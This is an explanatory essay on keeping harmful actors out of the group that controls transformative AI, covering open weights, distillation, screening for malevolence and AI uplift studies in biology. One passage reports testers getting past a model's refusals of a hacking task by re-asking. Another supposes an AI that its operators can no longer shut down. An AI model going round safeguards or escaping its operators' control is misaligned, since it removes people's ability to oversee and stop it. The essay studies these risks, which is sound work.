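# Keeping Harmful Actors out of the Group That Controls Transformative AI

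## What exclusivity means and why it was proposed

In artificial intelligence (AI) governance, exclusivity is the condition that the group that controls the most powerful AI stays closed to anyone who would use that control to cause a catastrophe. Stephen Casper introduced it in *Avoiding perpetual risk from TAI*, a short 2022 forum post. Casper was then at MIT and worked mostly on alignment, the technical problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. He argues in the post that alignment will not be enough.

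"TAI" stands for transformative AI, a term that Holden Karnofsky defined in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016) for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Roughly, it means AI that brings about a transition at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. The definition is based on the AI's effects, so a system doesn't need anything like a human mind to qualify. One that did little except speed up science enormously could count, and so could a sufficiently drastic advance in surveillance or autonomous weapons. Casper uses the term and also supposes that the technology is powerful enough to do "catastrophically dangerous things", which is much of the reason to keep anyone away from it.

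Casper starts by asking how the period of acute risk that begins with the arrival of TAI would end. Some people in AI safety hope that a single success would end it for good, because aligned AI could then help with every remaining problem. Casper, who traces this hope to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, grants that this might happen. But he argues that a great deal would have to be true of the TAI regime, which he defines as "whatever set of actors controls TAI".

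A regime in this sense may contain companies, states, AI systems or some mixture, and its members need not have a charter or even talk to each other. If three rival firms each hold a TAI system, the regime is those three firms.

Casper then sets out five requirements for avoiding perpetual risk:

- Exclusivity: the regime is closed to those who would cause havoc inside it.
- Benevolence: its members try to secure a good and lasting future, and do not pursue evil or short-sighted ends.
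- Stability: nobody overthrows the regime, and it does not decay into a worse one.
- Alignment: its members solve the technical problem well enough that their AI does not itself cause major risks.
- Resilience: when a disaster happens anyway, the world can respond and survive.

Resilience has a lower standing than the rest. Casper leaves it out of his summary and describes it as "really nice to have".

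Exclusivity belongs on the list separately because alignment can make a dangerous owner more dangerous. A commenter under the post suggested that solving alignment might also take care of benevolence. Casper partly agreed, replying that careful developers can compete better against careless ones if safety becomes cheaper. But this only works when the research helps careful developers in particular. He wrote that a terrorist with a powerful AI system well aligned with the terrorist's goals is "very bad".

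Casper concluded that exclusivity depends far more on making unsafe AI harder to build than on alignment research, which makes safer AI easier to build. Unsafe AI could be made harder to build through regulators, audits of companies and their models, or pressure on the hardware supply chain. He suspected that technically minded researchers were neglecting this work because alignment puzzles are more fun, and he wondered whether to move his own work towards it.

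Another commenter doubted that the problem was distinctive to AI. The commenter argued that if new technologies keep making irreversible destruction easier, the task is to govern a world that contains them, and access to TAI is only one source of power in that world. Casper declined to say whether the problem is mainly one of AI governance or of governance in general, but held that many of the useful measures are specific to AI. This seems sensible, since a regulator can audit an AI company without first working out how to govern destructive technologies in general.

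### What the condition requires

Casper writes that the regime, meaning the set of actors who control transformative AI, must be "effectively closed to those who would cause havoc if they joined it". Exclusivity holds for as long as no such actor joins.

This condition does not limit the size of *R*. A regime of two hundred members satisfies it if the regime has shut out every member of *H*, while a single-member regime would fail once a reckless second member got in. The regime is closed only to members of *H*, and other actors may join or leave.

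The group is "effectively" closed if dangerous actors do not in fact get in, even if they could in principle, so the condition does not require a perfect barrier. Casper does not quantify the tolerable risk of entry, which must depend on how much damage a single entrant could do.

"Joining" the group means gaining control of TAI, whether or not existing members agree. A company can join by building its own system, and a thief can join by copying someone else's.

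Control is also different from use. Millions of people use commercial chatbots without controlling the models, because the company can refuse a request, watch for abuse and close an account. Casper describes the actors he fears as those who would cause major risks if they could create and deploy TAI "without being stopped at some point in the process". That phrase provides a workable test, under which an actor is inside the regime if nobody else can stop them. A customer whose access depends on the company's consent is therefore outside, while someone who runs a private copy on their own machines is inside. The distinction isn't sharp, since a customer whom nobody is watching has, for a while, much of an owner's control.

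Finally, exclusivity concerns who joins the group once it exists. Casper classifies a founding member with terrible aims as a failure of benevolence, and a decent member who turns bad as a failure of stability.

### Monopoly, secrecy, licensing and nonproliferation

Four more familiar ideas lie close to exclusivity, and each of them comes apart from it.

Exclusivity can exist without a monopoly. For example, five careful companies could each hold TAI and keep every reckless actor away from it. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, use "exclusive" in the stronger sense of a monopoly. They propose that a single international institution be the only developer in the world permitted to build advanced AI, which would exclude every other developer, however harmless.

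Secrecy restricts information, but it does not guarantee exclusivity. Even if a laboratory keeps its methods completely secret, a dangerous rival can work them out independently.

Under a licensing law, a state forbids an activity to anyone without its permission. Even if a state carefully licensed the developers on its own territory, an unlicensed group in another country might build the same system.

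Nonproliferation is the closest of the four to exclusivity, and Casper's passing comparison with nuclear weapons brings it to mind. It means stopping a technology from spreading to new holders without taking it from those who already have it. If five states hold TAI and a sixth, cautious and well governed, acquires it, nonproliferation has failed but exclusivity is intact.

Any of these might still serve as a means to exclusivity, which is probably why people run them together.

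### How developers make and hold a frontier model

Whether a group can keep outsiders out depends on what they would need to join it. With present-day AI, they would need either the ingredients to build a frontier model (one of the most capable models of its time) or a way to access a finished one.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers make an AI model. They first collect an immense number of examples from across the internet, which workers clean and filter. They then run these examples through a neural network, a large web of connected processing nodes. Whenever the network makes a mistake, the training procedure slightly adjusts the strengths of the connections between nodes. This stage, called pre-training, takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers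 refine the model on narrower sets of examples or reward it for good answers. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

Compute means the chips and the software and infrastructure around them. The algorithms are the design of the network and the procedures for training it. Hausenloy and colleagues point out that compute is physical, so an inspector can find it, and that better algorithms reduce the amount of compute a developer needs to reach a given level of ability.

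Training produces the model's weights, the numbers that represent the strengths of the connections in its network. The weights are the valuable part, because anyone with a copy and enough compute to run it can use the model without training it.

Running a model costs far less than training one. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes tests that include a simulated attack on a corporate network, a job estimated to take a human expert about 20 hours. A long attempt at such a test, using 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), cost roughly $85 with two of Anthropic's Claude models and an estimated $1.19 with the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro, though the Chinese model did not get as far through the attack.

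A developer can keep the weights on its own machines and let people use the model over the internet. Users may go through a chat application or connect their own software through an application programming interface (API), which passes requests to the model and returns its answers. Some developers also let customers fine-tune a model (train it further for their own purposes) without giving them the weights. A developer may restrict any of this to approved users, which is known as gated access, or give outsiders no access at all. In all these cases, the developer can still withdraw any access it has given.

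The alternative is open-weight release, in which the developer publishes the model's weights for anyone to download. The Chinese company Moonshot AI unveiled its Kimi K3 model in July 2026 and within three days had so many customers that it stopped taking new subscriptions. Krywko reported in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (2026) that the company still planned to publish the full weights by the end of the month, so that other organisations could host and modify the model. Open-weight releases let researchers study a model closely, let users keep sensitive data on their own computers, and let groups that could never afford to train a frontier model adapt one.

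Once a developer releases a model's weights, nobody can take them back. Hosting sites can delete their own copies, but not the copies other people have downloaded. AISI adds that the developer permanently loses the power to monitor use, ban users or repair safeguards, and that people who hold the weights can often undo a model's training to refuse harmful requests. In AISI's tests, DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, and the testers got past this by asking a few more times. If a developer released the weights of a TAI system, everyone with enough compute would join the regime at once, and only a shortage of chips could keep a dangerous actor out.

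Others can also copy a model's abilities without obtaining its weights. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions, and it can take very little data. Bengio and colleagues report that some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from a leading one.

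Rivals can also copy a model's abilities by training their own models on its outputs, a method called distillation. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of them. Anthropic also reported that when it released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

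Anthropic competes with these laboratories and supports export controls against China, so it has an interest in the story being believed, although it describes the technical traces behind each attribution. A later accusation has met more doubt. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, a technology official in the Trump administration, alleged that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5 on a large scale, as Chow reported in *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (2026). Researchers quoted by Shen in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (2026) replied that evidence for the charge was lacking.

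Whatever the truth about Moonshot, distillation blurs the line between using a model and controlling one. With enough use, an outsider can end up owning a model with some of the same abilities. Distillation helps developers behind the frontier follow it more closely, but it cannot directly advance the frontier because it needs an existing model to learn from.

### The difficulties Casper named

Casper saw some hope for exclusivity, because the first developers of TAI might gain a large advantage over everyone else, and some industries, such as internet search, have proved very hard for newcomers to enter. But Casper expected problems from four sources.

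Rivals tend to be close behind. For example, OpenAI's DALL-E 2, Google's Imagen, Meta's Make-A-Video and Midjourney, which all generate images or video from text, came out between April and November 2022. The methods for excluding a competitor may be hard to carry out or illegal, since espionage is a crime and antitrust rules may prevent a firm from eliminating its competitors. A competitor in another part of the world may be especially hard to exclude. And where several actors share control, each has a reason to leave it to the others to keep outsiders out.

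The worry about close rivals is the easiest to check against later evidence, and that evidence supports it. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) looked up when a publicly available closed model had first reached the same score as each of the best open-weight models on a broad index of ability. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Earlier in the year, AISI tested only hacking skills and put the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

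These figures probably make the followers look somewhat closer to the leaders than they are. As Raschka notes, laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private, and a model can match another on an index but do worse at long, difficult tasks. Even so, the figures make Casper's problem look harder than his example did. In 2022 he was worried about a handful of companies reaching transformative AI at about the same time. Some of the companies a few months behind the leaders now publish their models' weights, so an ability that only two or three firms control may be on anyone's computer a few months later. Casper has since moved toward this view. In *Reframing AI Safety as a Neverending Institutional Challenge*, he expects transformative AI to spread and emphasizes institutions and preparedness.

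## Who counts as a bad actor

Keeping bad actors away from transformative AI requires saying who they are. Casper's test is whether an actor would cause major risks if nobody stopped them. Because this test is hypothetical, a person can meet it without having done anything wrong yet.

The test also doesn't depend on motive. An actor might want to destroy civilisation, might want to rule it, or might want neither and put it at risk anyway. Exclusivity has to cover all of these actors, but they call for different measures. A threat of punishment that would deter an ambitious general may not deter someone who expects to die in the attack.

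### The wish to destroy

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for people who would destroy civilisation even if they would suffer greatly for it themselves. Their motives could include ideological hatred, revenge, nihilism, extortion, delusion, or curiosity about what would happen. Bostrom infers that such people exist from the variety of human character, since among billions of people almost any act, however self-defeating, will appeal to somebody. Nobody has counted them, but he finds it plausible that they make up more than one person in a million, which would mean more than 8,000 people today.

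Bostrom suggests that halving the residual might cut the risk from technologies that let individuals cause mass destruction by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows how many destroyers such a technology would need. One invention might need only a single user, and another might need thousands. Suppose the residual has 8,000 members, and the number needed is as likely to lie between 1 and 10 as between 10 and 100, or between 100 and 1,000, and so on. Cutting the residual to 4,000 then prevents a catastrophe only if the number needed lies between 4,000 and 8,000. That is true in log 2 / log 8,000, or about 8 per cent, of the cases where 8,000 would have been enough.

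Bostrom makes an exception for the early years of a technology, when only a few specialists can use it. If they all work in one kind of laboratory, screening job applicants could keep a destructive person away from the technology for a while and give governments time to prepare other defences. Frontier AI partly fits this description because few organisations can train a leading model. But open-weight models are only months behind, so the early period could be short.

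Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, warns that the residual's membership changes, as that of the richest 1 per cent does, so the useful question is what turns somebody into a member. Ćirković proposes that totalitarianism radicalises a significant fraction of members. The effect is named after Ye Wenjie, a young astrophysicist in Cixin Liu's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. Totalitarian rule can produce destroyers among its believers, who learn to revel in rejecting ordinary values, and among people so disappointed in the world that they come to hate humanity. Ćirković therefore recommends deradicalisation and policies that limit totalitarian movements.

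In the same novel, an American billionaire reaches the same conviction through radical ecology. A novel can illustrate this mechanism, but it isn't evidence of how common it is. Ćirković's point about side effects is more useful. If governments watch everyone to catch the residual, and the surveillance becomes repressive, they may create more of the people they are looking for. Martin, in *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, identifies a similar conflict between guarding against rogue actors and keeping surveillance from spreading beyond its original purpose.

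### The wish to dominate

Would-be dictators need a world to rule, so they usually fall outside the apocalyptic residual. But transformative AI could make a dictator's rule permanent. In *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, Althaus and Baumann (2020) imagine Hitler or Stalin with obedient AI and technology that let them live forever. Nobody could overthrow such a ruler or outlive him.

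Althaus and Baumann focus on personality. They call people malevolent if they have very high levels of at least some of the "dark tetrad" traits: Machiavellianism (manipulating others for one's own ends), narcissism, psychopathy (which includes callousness and a lack of guilt) and sadism. People with these traits often crave power and may be unusually good at getting it. Althaus and Baumann's main historical examples are Hitler, Mao and Stalin, who seem to have shared such traits and were directly involved in several of the worst atrocities on record.

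They concede that this is only a correlation. Political instability or extremist ideology may matter more than character, and historians may look harder for dark traits in leaders who killed millions. They answer that some people who rose to power in autocratic systems, such as Mikhail Gorbachev, had more benevolent personalities and governed relatively well. This is suggestive, but we can't separate the effect of personality from that of circumstances by looking at a handful of selected rulers.

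A later essay, *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, puts more weight on belief. It defines a fanatic by absolute certainty, a division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and a willingness to use any means. It counts fanaticism as a major driver of eight of the ten worst atrocities since 1800, and attributes 69 per cent of the deaths from mass violence in that period, about 174 million, to fanatical actors. The ranking depends on debatable choices, such as splitting the Second World War into three entries, but the share of deaths would still be large if many of the events were reclassified.

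The essay also notes that the leaders of fanatical movements were often malignant narcissists, but their followers were frequently ordinary people looking for meaning and certainty. Even a perfect test for dark personalities would let many of those followers through.

### Recklessness

An actor can be reckless without hatred or ambition. In 1954, American scientists tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, which they expected to yield 6 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one of the bomb's two lithium isotopes would not contribute. Bostrom uses the error to construct a worse case, "Castle Bravissimo", in which the builders of the first atomic bomb calculate a 1 per cent chance that it will ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone, and need ten more years to settle the question. They would presumably want to wait, but they might go ahead for fear that Germany might not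 wait.

The scientists in this story gamble because they have a rival, and they might be careful without one. So exclusion may not be the best remedy for recklessness, and it could give the excluded competitor a reason to race. An agreement between the competitors could remove their reason to gamble.

Ambition and recklessness can also reinforce each other. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) offers the impression that early warnings about AI safety may have drawn "very power-oriented" founders to the companies that now lead the field. If this is right, publicity about a dangerous technology can attract the people who most need to be kept away from it.

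### Hard cases

Terrorist groups are the easiest to classify as bad actors, though not all of them want to destroy civilisation. Some want territory or a state of their own, and would lose everything if civilisation collapsed. They are still bad actors if they would kill millions to get what they want.

A rival government that would handle transformative AI carefully but is hostile to the group's existing members is harder to classify. It is a bad actor if it would use the AI to impose its rule on everyone else, but not if it would use the AI to grow richer and defend its borders, even though the members would not want it in the group.

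Bostrom describes a "safe first strike" situation, in which a technology gives whoever attacks first a decisive advantage. Two governments that both prefer peace might then attack out of mutual fear. Bostrom observes that this would be much less alarming if the two felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do. A hostile government could therefore cause a disaster by joining the group, even if it would have been harmless as the sole owner of the technology, so assessing each actor in isolation would not exclude it. Casper's condition can cover this government because it concerns those who would cause havoc "if they joined".

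A well-meaning company that cuts corners on safety is also a bad actor, because an accidental catastrophe can do as much harm as a deliberate one. But the company can change, and it makes sense to let it into the group that controls the AI once it has fixed its safety practices. The same terms shouldn't be offered to people who want mass death.

When a member company changes leadership, whether the new chief executive counts as a new entrant depends on whether the member is the company or the people who run it. If it is the company, the chief executive is not an entrant, and Casper would class any worsening in the company's conduct as a failure of stability. If the members are the people in command, the chief executive is an entrant, and exclusivity applies to the appointment. Casper's post fits the first reading better, since it describes the regime as a set of institutions. In either case,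 the group's admission check is out of date once control of the company changes.

Finally, Casper counts AI systems with aims of their own among the possible members. An AI system is under its operators' control while they can shut it down, and becomes a member once nobody can stop it. If its aims are harmful, this breaks two of Casper's requirements at once, since the developers have failed at alignment and an unwanted member has joined. Martin treats these problems separately and excludes from the study of misuse any catastrophe that an AI causes by clearly working against its operators' decisions. Casper's broader definition has a practical advantage, because under it a developer who has vetted every employee still has to consider whether the system itself could be an unwanted member.

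Descriptions of dangerous people fit AI systems badly. Members of the apocalyptic residual are willing to lose a great deal, but an AI system may have nothing comparable to lose. Nielsen similarly notes that the "diverse motivations" in Bostrom's definitions might have no clear meaning for life forms very different from humans. Althaus and Baumann still think AI systems could come to behave much like malevolent people if such behaviour proved useful in training. They compare this to evolution, in which psychopathy and sadism presumably survived because they sometimes helped those who had them.

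### Why intent is hard to screen for

The human applicants whom gatekeepers most need to identify have the strongest reasons to hide. Althaus and Baumann point out that psychologists mostly diagnose malevolence in people who have committed crimes or run into severe personal problems. One common psychopathy checklist has 20 items in two groups, one covering cruelty, grandiosity, manipulativeness and a lack of guilt, and the other covering impulsiveness, reactive anger and a lack of realistic goals. A cruel, manipulative person with excellent self-control would get a lower total score than an equally cruel and manipulative person who is impulsive, but is probably more dangerous.

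Most tests of these traits are interviews or questionnaires, which a clever candidate can pass by lying. Asking former colleagues is better, but the candidate may have charmed or bribed them. Brain scans might be harder to fake, but to develop a test based on them, researchers would need known examples of malevolent people, and those are mostly people who didn't manage to avoid being diagnosed.

A person with sincere moral convictions can still be a bad actor. *What is malevolence?* notes that Stalin repeatedly risked his life and imprisonment for communism. It adds that highly narcissistic people may honestly believe that they alone can save the world.

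Dark traits are also far too common to be grounds for exclusion by themselves. The follow-up cites a meta-analysis by Sanz-García and colleagues (2021), which combined 16 samples totalling 11,497 adults and found that about 4.5 per cent had psychopathy. The rate was 12.9 per cent in samples from certain professional groups, including managers and executives, and 1.2 per cent in the general population when measured with the stricter checklist. A laboratory that used the broader threshold behind the 4.5 per cent figure would reject some 4,500 of every 100,000 randomly chosen applicants, almost none of whom would ever have caused a catastrophe. Since the traits lie on a continuum, any threshold is somewhat arbitrary.

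Employers with more at stake investigate a candidate's past. Althaus and Baumann write that investigators for a top-secret security clearance interview current and former spouses, colleagues, friends and neighbours, review medical and psychiatric records, and sometimes use a polygraph. Few people would accept this for a routine job. A personal history is harder to fake than answers to a questionnaire, but a patient bad actor with a clean record can still pass.

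Althaus and Baumann want researchers to develop tests of malevolence that nobody can manipulate. In *Risks from malevolent actors*, a profile of the problem for people choosing careers, 80,000 Hours thinks working on it could be among the best ways to improve the long-term future, but knows of fewer high-impact opportunities there than in its top priority areas.

### What a very good test would achieve

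Suppose that 100,000 people apply for positions that would give them control of a transformative AI system, and that 10 of them are harmful. The gatekeepers have a test that catches 90 per cent of harmful applicants and rejects 1 per cent of the rest. They would reject about 9 harmful applicants and about 1,000 harmless ones.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 9 | 1,000 | 1,009 |
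| Admitted | 1 | 98,990 | 98,991 |
| All applicants | 10 | 99,990 | 100,000 |

Only about one in 112 rejected applicants is harmful. The test is accurate, but harmless people so outnumber harmful ones that even a 1 per cent error rate means many harmless people are rejected.

Whether the group is "effectively closed" depends on how much harm a single entrant can do. If ten harmful applicants each have an independent 10 per cent chance of passing, one gets in on average, and the chance that at least one gets in is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. So if a single entrant could cause a catastrophe, the gatekeepers would more likely than not have failed. To reduce the chance of any harmful entry to about 1 per cent, they would need a test that catches 99.9 per cent of harmful applicants.

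Adding a second test of the same quality would cut the share of harmful applicants who pass to 1 per cent only if the two tests were independent. They probably wouldn't be, because someone who can lie through one can probably lie through the other. The second test would also nearly double the number of harmless people rejected.

Considering fewer people would be more effective. With 1,000 applicants from the same population, the expected number of harmful entrants falls from 1 to 0.01. The gatekeepers could also give each person less power. If a colleague can block an employee's actions, that employee does not control the AI, so a laboratory could survive hiring a harmful person who could not act alone.

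When the applicants are states or large companies, there are few of them, and each has a long record that gatekeepers can study in depth. But mistakenly rejecting one does more harm, because a rejected state may be able to build the technology itself and will have a grievance.

### Who may apply the label

The people who decide who is dangerous have their own interests. Althaus and Baumann warn that governments might falsely label their political opponents as psychopaths. They also observe that people too readily assume their opponents have bad intentions and are too slow to notice misdeeds on their own side.

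In a comment on *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, a Chinese-Indonesian doctoral student in sociology objected that the essay focused on the danger from zealots and neglected worldviews whose followers consider them rational and universal. The student cited Indonesia's anti-communist purges of 1965–66, which killed between 500,000 and 1 million people with encouragement and intelligence support from Western powers.

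One of the essay's authors agreed that the United States bore substantial responsibility for the killings, but blamed them on fanatical anti-communism and called them a failure of liberal democracies to live up to their principles. Other commenters replied that communists can say much the same about the crimes of communist regimes. The author answered that liberal democracies differ because they have courts, elections and a free press that can expose and correct their crimes, whereas one-party rule removes such checks by design.

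This is a good argument for preferring institutions with checks. It is a weaker argument for letting governments with checks decide alone who is dangerous, because in the Indonesian case the correction came long after the deaths. It would be fairer to examine what constrains every applicant and every existing member.

How sharp the dispute is depends on the basis for exclusion. If gatekeepers exclude actors for their conduct, they rely on evidence that others can check, such as past attacks, broken agreements or poor safety practices, and an excluded actor can be readmitted if its conduct improves. But with transformative AI, this kind of exclusion might come too late, because an actor's first offence could cause a catastrophe.

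Exclusion by capability denies every outsider the means to build or run the technology, so gatekeepers don't have to judge anyone's intentions. Hausenloy and colleagues, for example, would allow only one international developer. This approach stops even bad actors who have hidden their intentions perfectly. It also shuts out every harmless actor, and these actors can fairly ask why the existing members deserve more trust than they do.

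Nationality is the easiest criterion to apply, and export controls against China already rely partly on it. One serious argument for using it is that a government may be able to force companies on its territory to hand over their technology, so a careful company in a reckless state may not be able to stay careful. But that argument is about the government's powers, and it applies to any country whose government has them. Nationality is nearly worthless as evidence of what an individual intends. If Bostrom is right about the variety of human character, every large country has some people in the "apocalyptic residual", those who would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves. A laboratory that hires only its own citizens therefore turns away many harmless foreigners and can still hire dangerous citizens.

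## The argument that a few harmful actors are enough

Casper argues for exclusivity in a few lines, which are easier to test as numbered steps:

1. Some actors would cause a catastrophe if they could.
2. Control of transformative AI would let them.
3. Nothing else would reliably stop them.
4. Therefore, the group that controls transformative AI must keep them out.

The conclusion also assumes that keeping harmful actors out is possible and would do less harm than the catastrophe. A worldwide police state, for example, might do at least as much harm.

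Premise 3 is the most contested. Police, fear of retaliation or good defences might stop an attacker who already has the technology, in which case exclusion would be only one of several options. But premise 3 matters only if somebody would cause a catastrophe given the means, and transformative AI would provide those means.

### Whether anyone would do it

Bostrom supports premise 1 with a thought experiment about "easy nukes". In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Building a bomb turned out to take several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom supposes instead that anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery.

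Szilard would have wanted to keep this secret, but he could hardly persuade other physicists to stay quiet without telling them why. If the government had closed the physics departments, the dismissed physicists would have wondered why, and some would have guessed right. Scientists abroad would have made the same discovery independently. After the first few cities were destroyed, governments might have confiscated glass and batteries, paid informants and executed people for possessing the materials. Bostrom calls this the optimistic version. In the pessimistic one, societies split into factions that fight each other with nuclear weapons until nobody can assemble another bomb.

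Bostrom generalises this into the vulnerable world hypothesis, which holds that at some level of technology the devastation of civilisation becomes extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably prevent crimes by individuals and small groups, no institution reliably solves global coordination problems, and people have a wide range of motives. By devastation he means an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in global output of more than 50 per cent that lasts over a decade. He treats the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

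"Easy nukes" is an example of what Bostrom calls a Type-1 vulnerability, a technology so destructive and easy to use that the apocalyptic residual would probably devastate civilisation with it. A more destructive technology could be harder to use and still qualify. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to make one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If they could instead use that year to make a pathogen that kills billions after a single release, Bostrom expects that civilisation would probably fall within a few years.

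This argument assumes that some people are willing to cause mass harm. Bostrom expects such people to exist because human character varies. He also cites Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda, which both sought nuclear and biological weapons and, he thinks, would probably have used them.

Aum, a Japanese religious sect whose leader preached a coming apocalypse, is an especially useful case because it had money and trained scientists. In 1993 its members sprayed anthrax bacteria from a rooftop in Tokyo, but they had grown a strain that vets use for vaccination, and nobody is known to have died. In 1995 they released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands. Aum is good evidence for premise 1 because it wanted to kill on a huge scale. It also shows why the truth of premise 1 isn't enough for a catastrophe, since the sect lacked the skill to make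 its weapons work as intended.

In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) doubts that small groups can do more and more damage with guns, germs, planes or computers, as many people in the technology industry fear. He had yet to see a data series that shows such a trend. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone cannot kill more people today than 2,000 years ago. He also quotes the researcher Anders Sandberg, who compared weapons on an index of lethality and found nuclear weapons and AK-47 rifles about equally lethal per dollar. Hydrogen bombs are far deadlier than any earlier weapon, but the heavier weapons need large support teams.

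Kelly's claim seems too strong. In 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew the airliner into a mountain, killing 149 other people. A lone killer in antiquity would have struggled to kill that many. Sandberg's comparison is harder to dismiss, although a commenter under Hanson's post pointed out that thieves don't pay what a weapon cost to build. This applies more strongly to AI than to bombs, since a thief can copy a model's weights for almost nothing.

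The missing trend is evidence against the idea that the world is growing steadily more vulnerable. It is weaker evidence against "easy nukes", which depends on one discovery, because no data from before the discovery would show it coming. The missing trend does not affect premise 1, since Hanson doubts what small groups can do, not what they want.

Hanson also worries about the downsides of exclusion. Lawyers say that "bad cases make bad law", and he fears that governments will likewise make bad policies if they design them around extreme and unlikely scenarios. There are equally extreme scenarios in which too much government causes the disaster, and it is very hard to weigh the two kinds against each other.

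### What AI adds to an attacker's abilities

Premise 2 is partly true by definition. Casper supposes that transformative AI is powerful enough to do catastrophically dangerous things, so the argument doesn't cover a system that could not help anyone do them. It is still an open question how much an attacker would need besides the AI. A large state already has scientists, factories and money, but a lone attacker may have only the AI. If AI cannot replace skilled people and equipment, far fewer bad actors could cause a catastrophe with it.

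Biology provides the best-designed test so far. By early 2025, AI models were beating biologists on written questions. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting problems in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. But nobody knew whether a beginner could use such answers to succeed in the laboratory.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had very little laboratory experience. In the trial, 77 of them could use the internet and large language models (LLMs, the kind of AI behind chatbots), and the other 76 could use only the internet. The models were the best available from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that screen for dangerous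 requests. For eight weeks the participants worked in a laboratory on tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus not known to cause disease. They received safety training, but nobody taught them the techniques.

The researchers mainly measured how many people completed the three central tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five without it (6.6 per cent), a difference well within chance. A larger share of the AI users succeeded at growing cells (68.8 per cent compared with 55.3 per cent), but this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. When the researchers later pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They also tracked 22 intermediate steps, and for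 21 of them, a larger share of people reached the step with AI than without it.

This is evidence against premise 2 for beginners using the chatbots of mid-2025, but it isn't strong, because so few people in either group finished the central tasks. Even if AI had doubled the odds of finishing them, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting the effect. Participants also had an advantage over a real attacker, since the researchers supplied a working laboratory and all the materials.

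The result surprised people who study the subject. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict it: 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions. The median prediction was that 27 per cent of the AI users would succeed. The virologists' prediction, 40 per cent, was the furthest from the result.

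The same people put the chance of a very large human-caused outbreak in 2028, accidental or deliberate, at a median of 0.3 per cent. Those who answered again after seeing the results lowered it to 0.2 per cent. When Parry and colleagues asked them to imagine a later trial in which 25 per cent of AI users and 5 per cent of the others succeeded, the median rose from 0.3 to 0.7 per cent. They therefore expected a fivefold gain in laboratory success to roughly double the chance of such an outbreak, presumably because an outbreak depends on much besides beginners' skill.

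AI helps beginners far more on work that can be done entirely at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang (2026) gave novices biological problems relevant to weapons, with up to 13 hours for the most involved ones. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also beat experts without AI on three of the four problem sets that the experts had attempted. The models often did better working alone than the novices did using them.

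Participants in the laboratory trial had two kinds of trouble. The models often gave them wrong DNA sequences and reagents, which better models should fix. The participants also had to learn manual laboratory skills, and both groups rated YouTube more useful for this than any single AI model. A better chatbot may not help much with those skills, but a system that could run laboratory equipment itself would not need the beginner to have them. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case for the most advanced AI, or for AI combined with tools that automate laboratory work. Transformative AI would presumably be much closer to that combination than to a chatbot from 2025.

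Developers' own findings from 2026 are more worrying, mainly because they concern newer models and more skilled users. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it could help someone make a known weapon, and the higher one if it could replace the rare expertise needed to make a new kind. In June, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 had reached only the lower threshold. But the company said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models, and thought that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help attackers who, like Aum, are well resourced.

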